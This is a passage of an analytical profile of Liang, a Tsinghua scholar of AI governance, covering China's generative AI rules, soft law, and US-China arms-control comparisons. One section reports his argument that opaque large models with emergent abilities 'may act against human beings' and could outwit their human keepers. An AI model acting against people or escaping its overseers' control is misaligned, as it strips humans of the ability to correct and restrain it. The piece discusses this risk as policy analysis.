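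On 5 August 2026, Liang lectured on the ethics of AI to more than 300 contestants from around the world, as part of a series of lectures and discussions he led with Virgílio Almeida, a Brazilian professor and fellow laureate. Liang took part as I-AIIG's representative, which fits Tsinghua's account of who won the prize.

### Research and reports on AI

It is harder to tell what Liang has written at the institute. I-AIIG features three research papers on its home page without naming their authors. All three concern the public or the government as users of AI. Liang may well have co-written some of them, but without the names they are evidence only of the institute's research.

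One of the papers, *The decision-making by citizens*, examines how automated responders affect people's willingness to contact the government with a request or complaint. It compares "rule-driven" responders, which follow instructions written in advance, with "learning-driven" ones, which work out their answers from data. The main finding is that both kinds make people less likely to get in touch, and that the learning-driven kind has the larger effect. If this holds in practice, a city that installs a chatbot could see complaints fall without solving any more problems, and officials could easily mistake that for success.

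*Exploring cross-national divide in government adoption of artificial intelligence* examines why some governments use much more AI than others. It treats adoption as a matter of degree instead of sorting countries into users and non-users, and it uses "explainable AI" techniques to estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. These techniques can rank the national characteristics associated with high adoption, but they can't show by themselves that a characteristic causes it. For example, rich countries tend to have both better digital networks and more skilled officials, so a model may attribute the effect of one to the other.

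The third paper, *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?*, compares people's expectations and knowledge of AI in different technological contexts.

Liang has a firmer connection with I-AIIG's AI Application Scenarios series, which he introduced at the Shanghai forum on 18 July 2026. The series documents how China uses AI in education, finance, government services and intelligent transport, and the institute is preparing volumes on logistics, telecommunications, culture and tourism, energy, and the creative industries. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) doesn't say who wrote or edited the volumes, so Liang may only have presented them. The subject does fit his years of research on how Chinese industries adopt new technology.

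In the forum's main research launch, Xue presented the World AI Capacity Index, which I-AIIG issued as a draft for consultation. The index covers 92 countries and defines capacity as the ability to turn computing power, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. It scores governance together with development, and its authors concluded that in many countries development was running ahead of governance. The scores in such an index depend heavily on how its makers weight the parts.

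At the forum, Liang also chaired a panel on what China can contribute to global AI governance. The panel discussed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), energy use and self-driving vehicles. It included Gan Bin, who heads standardisation at Huawei, the company Liang's early research on patents focused on.

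## Public positions on AI regulation and international cooperation

Liang's best-documented comments on AI regulation date from August 2023 to April 2026. Most appeared in Chinese state media (*Science and Technology Daily*, the broadcaster CGTN and the English-language newspaper *China Daily*). These outlets rarely publish criticism of government policy, so his comments there show what he is willing to defend in public but very little of what he doubts. The best source for his doubts is a 2024 academic article.

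### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer the public services that generate text, images or other content. These companies must use lawful training data, protect personal information and handle complaints. If a service can influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, called this the world's first licensing requirement for such services.

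The government had published a much stricter draft in April 2023. Kawashima (2025) writes that the draft covered everything from a model's development to its public release, and that the July version turned sharply towards innovation. Kawashima's paper, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, is a Japanese study of how the rules balance control and innovation.

Liang told *Science and Technology Daily* that the generative AI measures reflected a change in governance, with regulators adopting a more flexible method for a technology whose effects they couldn't predict. The article, *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023), includes only that one sentence from him, and most of its praise comes from another academic, Yin Ximing. "Flexible" fairly describes the change since April but leaves out the politics. According to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative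 AI, but leaves room for innovation*, the main purpose was still to assert control.

### Clear limits as a help to industry

Liang explained his views on regulation most fully to CGTN in March 2024. AI companies had complained that they were already developing slowly and that new rules would slow them further. Liang answered that developing AI is riskier for companies without a "red line".

He didn't explain how the risk arises, but two causes are likely. Companies and their investors can't plan when they don't know what the state will punish, and one company's scandal can turn customers and officials against the whole industry.

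The Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 supports the point about planning. It came with very little warning, and Angela Zhang writes that this erratic policy deterred investment in consumer technology. Those companies would have been better off with limits they knew in advance, but that benefit shrinks if the government keeps changing the rules.

Zhang's main finding is harder for Liang to answer. She argues that China's recent AI rules "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and serve mainly to signal to the industry that the state wants growth. The government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to restrain them. She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but warns that regulators may fall behind and fail to prevent accidents.

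Liang told CGTN that regulation both deals with the risks and helps the industry. If Zhang is right, the rules do help companies, but because they demand little, not for the reason Liang gives. They are therefore not evidence that stricter rules would help too.

Zhang's judgement is a little too sweeping. The rules that CGTN cited in the interview require providers to label AI-generated pictures and videos, and forbid AI content that infringes people's rights over their own image. If officials enforce them, these rules give some protection to people whose faces appear in fake videos.

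### "Uncontrollable risk"

In the same interview, Liang also made a safety argument for compulsory limits. He called the inner workings of large models a "black box" and said that a model "may act against human beings". His reason was that large models show emergent abilities, which appear as models grow and which nobody deliberately built in. He called the danger an "uncontrollable risk" because science can't yet explain these abilities.

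Liang compared the problem to telling a monkey how to behave. He said people can't explain to a different kind of intelligence what is good for humans, so "you can only put it in the zoo" or impose restrictions by force.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Chatbots, unlike monkeys, communicate fluently, but it is hard to know whether what they write reliably predicts what they will do. A zoo also works only because the keepers are cleverer than the animals, and the models that worry people most might outwit their keepers.

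There is a gap in the argument too. An ability that nobody can explain may be harmless, so Liang needs a further reason for restricting a model before it has done any damage. The obvious one is that some damage would be too great to repair. He came close to saying so in February 2025, when he wrote in *China Daily* that AI could outpace regulation, "leading to catastrophic consequences". That is milder than the position of Zeng Yi, who helped to build China's AI safety association. Zeng warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could lead to human extinction, a speech that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites. (MIRI is an American research institute concerned with the same danger.)

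China's rules do little about the uncontrollable risk that Liang describes. The interim measures exempt research and development that the public can't access, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking them. Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, explains in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that the measures deal mainly with services and the content they produce, and leave room for developing the models themselves. Liang's risk is hypothetical, and Zhang counts it as a strength that Chinese regulation responds to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios".

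Some Chinese lawyers reject his approach more directly. In *中國人工智能立法*, an essay on China's future AI law, the legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia (2026) argues against early, strict and comprehensive regulation driven by "risk anxiety", because it treats all AI alike, whatever its stage of development, level of ability or use. This is a good objection to restricting every model, but a much weaker one to limiting only the few most capable, which may be all that Liang had in mind.

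### Criticism of Chinese policy

Three months after the CGTN interview, the Chinese journal *E-Government* published *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* (2024), an article on "soft law" by Zeng Xiong, Liang and Zhang Hui. Soft law means rules that the state doesn't enforce, such as ethical guidelines, voluntary standards and company pledges. Liang and his co-authors argue that AI needs such rules because legislation is slow and rigid, while the technology changes quickly and crosses borders. They then explain why China's soft law works badly.

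Liang and his co-authors write that most industry self-regulation has no penalties or supervision, so nobody can tell whether it has any effect. One internet industry association had issued dozens of pledges and appeals, but companies rarely reported finding them useful in practice. Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba had all set up ethics committees, but the researchers found no published cases or transparency reports from them.

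They are just as critical of how China writes its AI standards. The standards bodies are "semi-governmental" and work from the top down. Drafters usually settle the text among their own contacts before asking for public comment, which puts small companies at a disadvantage. Wang and Liang had made this complaint about Chinese standards in 2016. The rules also contradict each other. The 2021 car data regulations, for example, treat heart rhythm as a biometric identifier, while the national biometrics standards don't.

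Zeng and colleagues warn regulators not to use soft law to impose rules that are binding in practice, because this bypasses the legislative process and extends regulators' power too far. They call for faster AI legislation, wider consultation, and ethics committees that publish their cases.

The paper criticizes how China makes and enforces its rules but doesn't challenge their aims, including the state's control over what chatbots may say. Liang is the second of three authors, so he may not have written its harshest sentences.

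Liang and his co-authors revised the article in December 2023, so he had already put his name to it when he gave CGTN a favourable account of Chinese regulation. Someone can think that China has made a useful start and still find its ethics committees empty, but a viewer who saw only the interview would not have guessed that he held the second view.

### Chinese AI law in 2026

China has not enacted the legislation that the article called for. In June 2023 the government announced plans for a general AI law, and observers expected a draft in late 2024. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft by the summer of 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. In July 2026 the state planning agency said it would speed up work on the law.

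In the meantime, the government has continued to write separate rules for separate problems:

- Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label, along with hidden data in the file that identifies its origin.
- Since March 2026, trial rules have required organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees. Outside experts may also have to review high-risk work, including highly autonomous systems in settings where safety is critical.
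- Since July 2026, providers of AI companions have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and to guard against emotional dependence.

The ethics rules come closest to what Liang has asked for. They make a voluntary practice mandatory, as Zeng and colleagues wanted, and they apply to some of the systems that people might lose control of. There is no sign that the article influenced the rules, and the government was already moving in this direction. It already had a measure on ethics reviews of science and technology, which Zeng and colleagues urged it to implement.

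Enforcement has increased as well. In April 2026 the internet regulator began a campaign against AI services that had failed to register, label their content or screen it properly. By July it had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Angela Zhang wrote before these changes, so her description of Chinese leniency is partly out of date. But her point was about protecting the public, and the totals don't show how many cases involved harm to users rather than missing paperwork or forbidden speech.

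### Global rules and the arms control comparison

Liang argues that international AI rules can't work without China. "This is the same as climate change," he told CGTN. He said China has so many users of digital tools that it may be the first country to face many of the problems.

Liang's climate comparison is stronger than the reason he gave for it. China produces about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, so the world can't meet any global target unless China cuts its emissions. Having many users is only a reason to learn from China's experience. A better reason to include China in an AI agreement is that a dangerous model built in a country outside the agreement could harm people everywhere, and China is one of the few countries able to build one. Still, climate diplomacy is not an encouraging precedent, because nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement but each sets its own target.

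Liang also asked why countries that agreed on nuclear arms control during the Cold War couldn't do the same for AI. This is a fair point about politics. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties because both feared an accident or an endless arms race, even though they traded far less with each other than the United States and China do now.

Verification is much harder for AI than for long-range missiles. The 1972 limits on those missiles were workable because governments owned all of them and satellites could count the silos. Private companies build most advanced AI models, in data centres that also do ordinary computing. An inspector could count the buildings without knowing what was running inside them, and anybody who obtained a finished model could copy it like any other file. Governments could make it harder to train a very large model in secret by tracking the most advanced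 chips and the largest data centres, but they couldn't detect a copied model that way.

Cold War agreements that needed no inspections are a better guide. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents. China and the United States could make similar promises about AI incidents without opening their laboratories to each other. Presidents Biden and Xi already made one simple agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That was relatively easy because it concerned weapons that the two governments own and required nothing of companies.

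An article on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is more sceptical than Liang about a single framework for governing AI risk, which it calls "neither achievable nor necessary". It argues that countries should learn to manage their different views of the risks.

### The charge that Western states exclude others

Liang has repeatedly blamed the West for the lack of agreement. In 2024 he told CGTN that the United States and some other Western countries were shutting others out of AI development "in the name of so-called security and value". In *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (Liang, 2025), published in *China Daily* a few days before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, he wrote that Western countries had formed "exclusive circles" out of ideology. He named two other obstacles: the Global South's lack of infrastructure and skills, and a fragmented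 system in which countries compete to set the standards.

The wording is close to the official line. China had already objected to exclusive groups and ideological divisions in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Wei (2026) makes the same accusation of exclusion and fragmentation in *为携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系贡献中国方案*, a *People's Daily* article praising a speech by Xi. Liang may well believe this accusation, but he adds little evidence of his own.

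The article lists the 2023 summit in Britain and the 2024 summit in South Korea as signs of a growing consensus. It doesn't mention that China attended the British summit and signed its declaration, even though Liang had cited that summit a year earlier as an example of a meeting that had to involve China. At the Paris summit, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

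Other evidence supports his charge better. On the second day of the British summit, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to test new models before release. China was also not in the network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024. American export controls exclude Chinese companies from AI development more directly, by keeping the most advanced chips from them. Western governments have therefore been willing to talk to China about AI risks, but not to share testing or technology with it.

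Liang does not mention that China also excludes foreign companies. As Angela Zhang notes, in early 2023 the Chinese authorities barred Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT on their platforms, and Apple later had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

Relations improved in 2026. On 30 April, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke about existential risks from AI at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. In May, the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS. Pekingnology reported plans for dedicated talks on AI safety in mid-September, the first since Trump's return to office. These steps weaken the claim that Washington won't deal with Beijing, though a dialogue falls well short of the shared rules Liang wants.

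China has meanwhile started its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, days after the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance. The organisation gives developing countries another place to be heard, which would help with one of Liang's three obstacles. But he had called for an inclusive mechanism within the UN, and a separate body led by China will worsen another obstacle, fragmentation, if the United States and its allies stay out. Chinese leaders say they want wider support. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reported that in October, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang invited a Tsinghua advisory board chaired by Apple's Tim Cook to take part in the organisation's development.

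### Development, open source and Europe

Liang's later statements focus more on spreading AI than on restraining it. His February 2025 article endorsed the Chinese position that a failure to develop is "the greatest insecurity". In September 2025 he discussed China's new AI+ International Cooperation Initiative with *China Daily*. He said advanced generative models should remain "a shared resource", and that past industrial revolutions succeeded because people widely adopted new technologies, not only because someone invented them.

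He also complained that developers train many AI systems on English-language data, according to China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025). The same criticism had appeared outside state media, in stronger terms, in the journal article by Zeng and colleagues, which linked the dominance of English to "technological imperialism".

In October 2025 he praised China's Global Governance Initiative, a broad proposal for reforming international institutions. *Expert*, a short CGTN report on the initiative, quotes him as saying that it could help build a system "not about winners or losers". He acknowledged that national interests diverge, but the report gives no example of a conflict that the initiative would resolve.

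Liang was more measured in his April 2026 keynote, calling for "a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention", according to I-AIIG. This phrase doesn't specify which should take priority when a model is both useful and dangerous.

That choice is most difficult for open-source models. In discussions at the same conference, Liang said that open-source development promotes innovation and cooperation but also requires stronger governance. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it. Zeng and colleagues had noted that criminals can adapt open models to write phishing messages and malicious software. Liang's support for open source is therefore hard to reconcile with his comparison to arms control, unless he would make an exception for the most capable models, which he does not do in any of these statements.

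His proposal for Europe is more practical. In the same discussions, he described China and Europe as highly complementary in self-driving vehicles and healthcare, and called for more dialogue on standards. Companies can follow a common standard without their governments agreeing on politics. For example, Fu Bo (2026) reports in *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* that a Swiss company certified Huawei in March 2026 under an international standard for managing AI, covering nearly 100 sites worldwide. Getting European regulators to accept Chinese test reports on self-driving cars will be harder, because they would be relying on those reports for the safety of their own roads.
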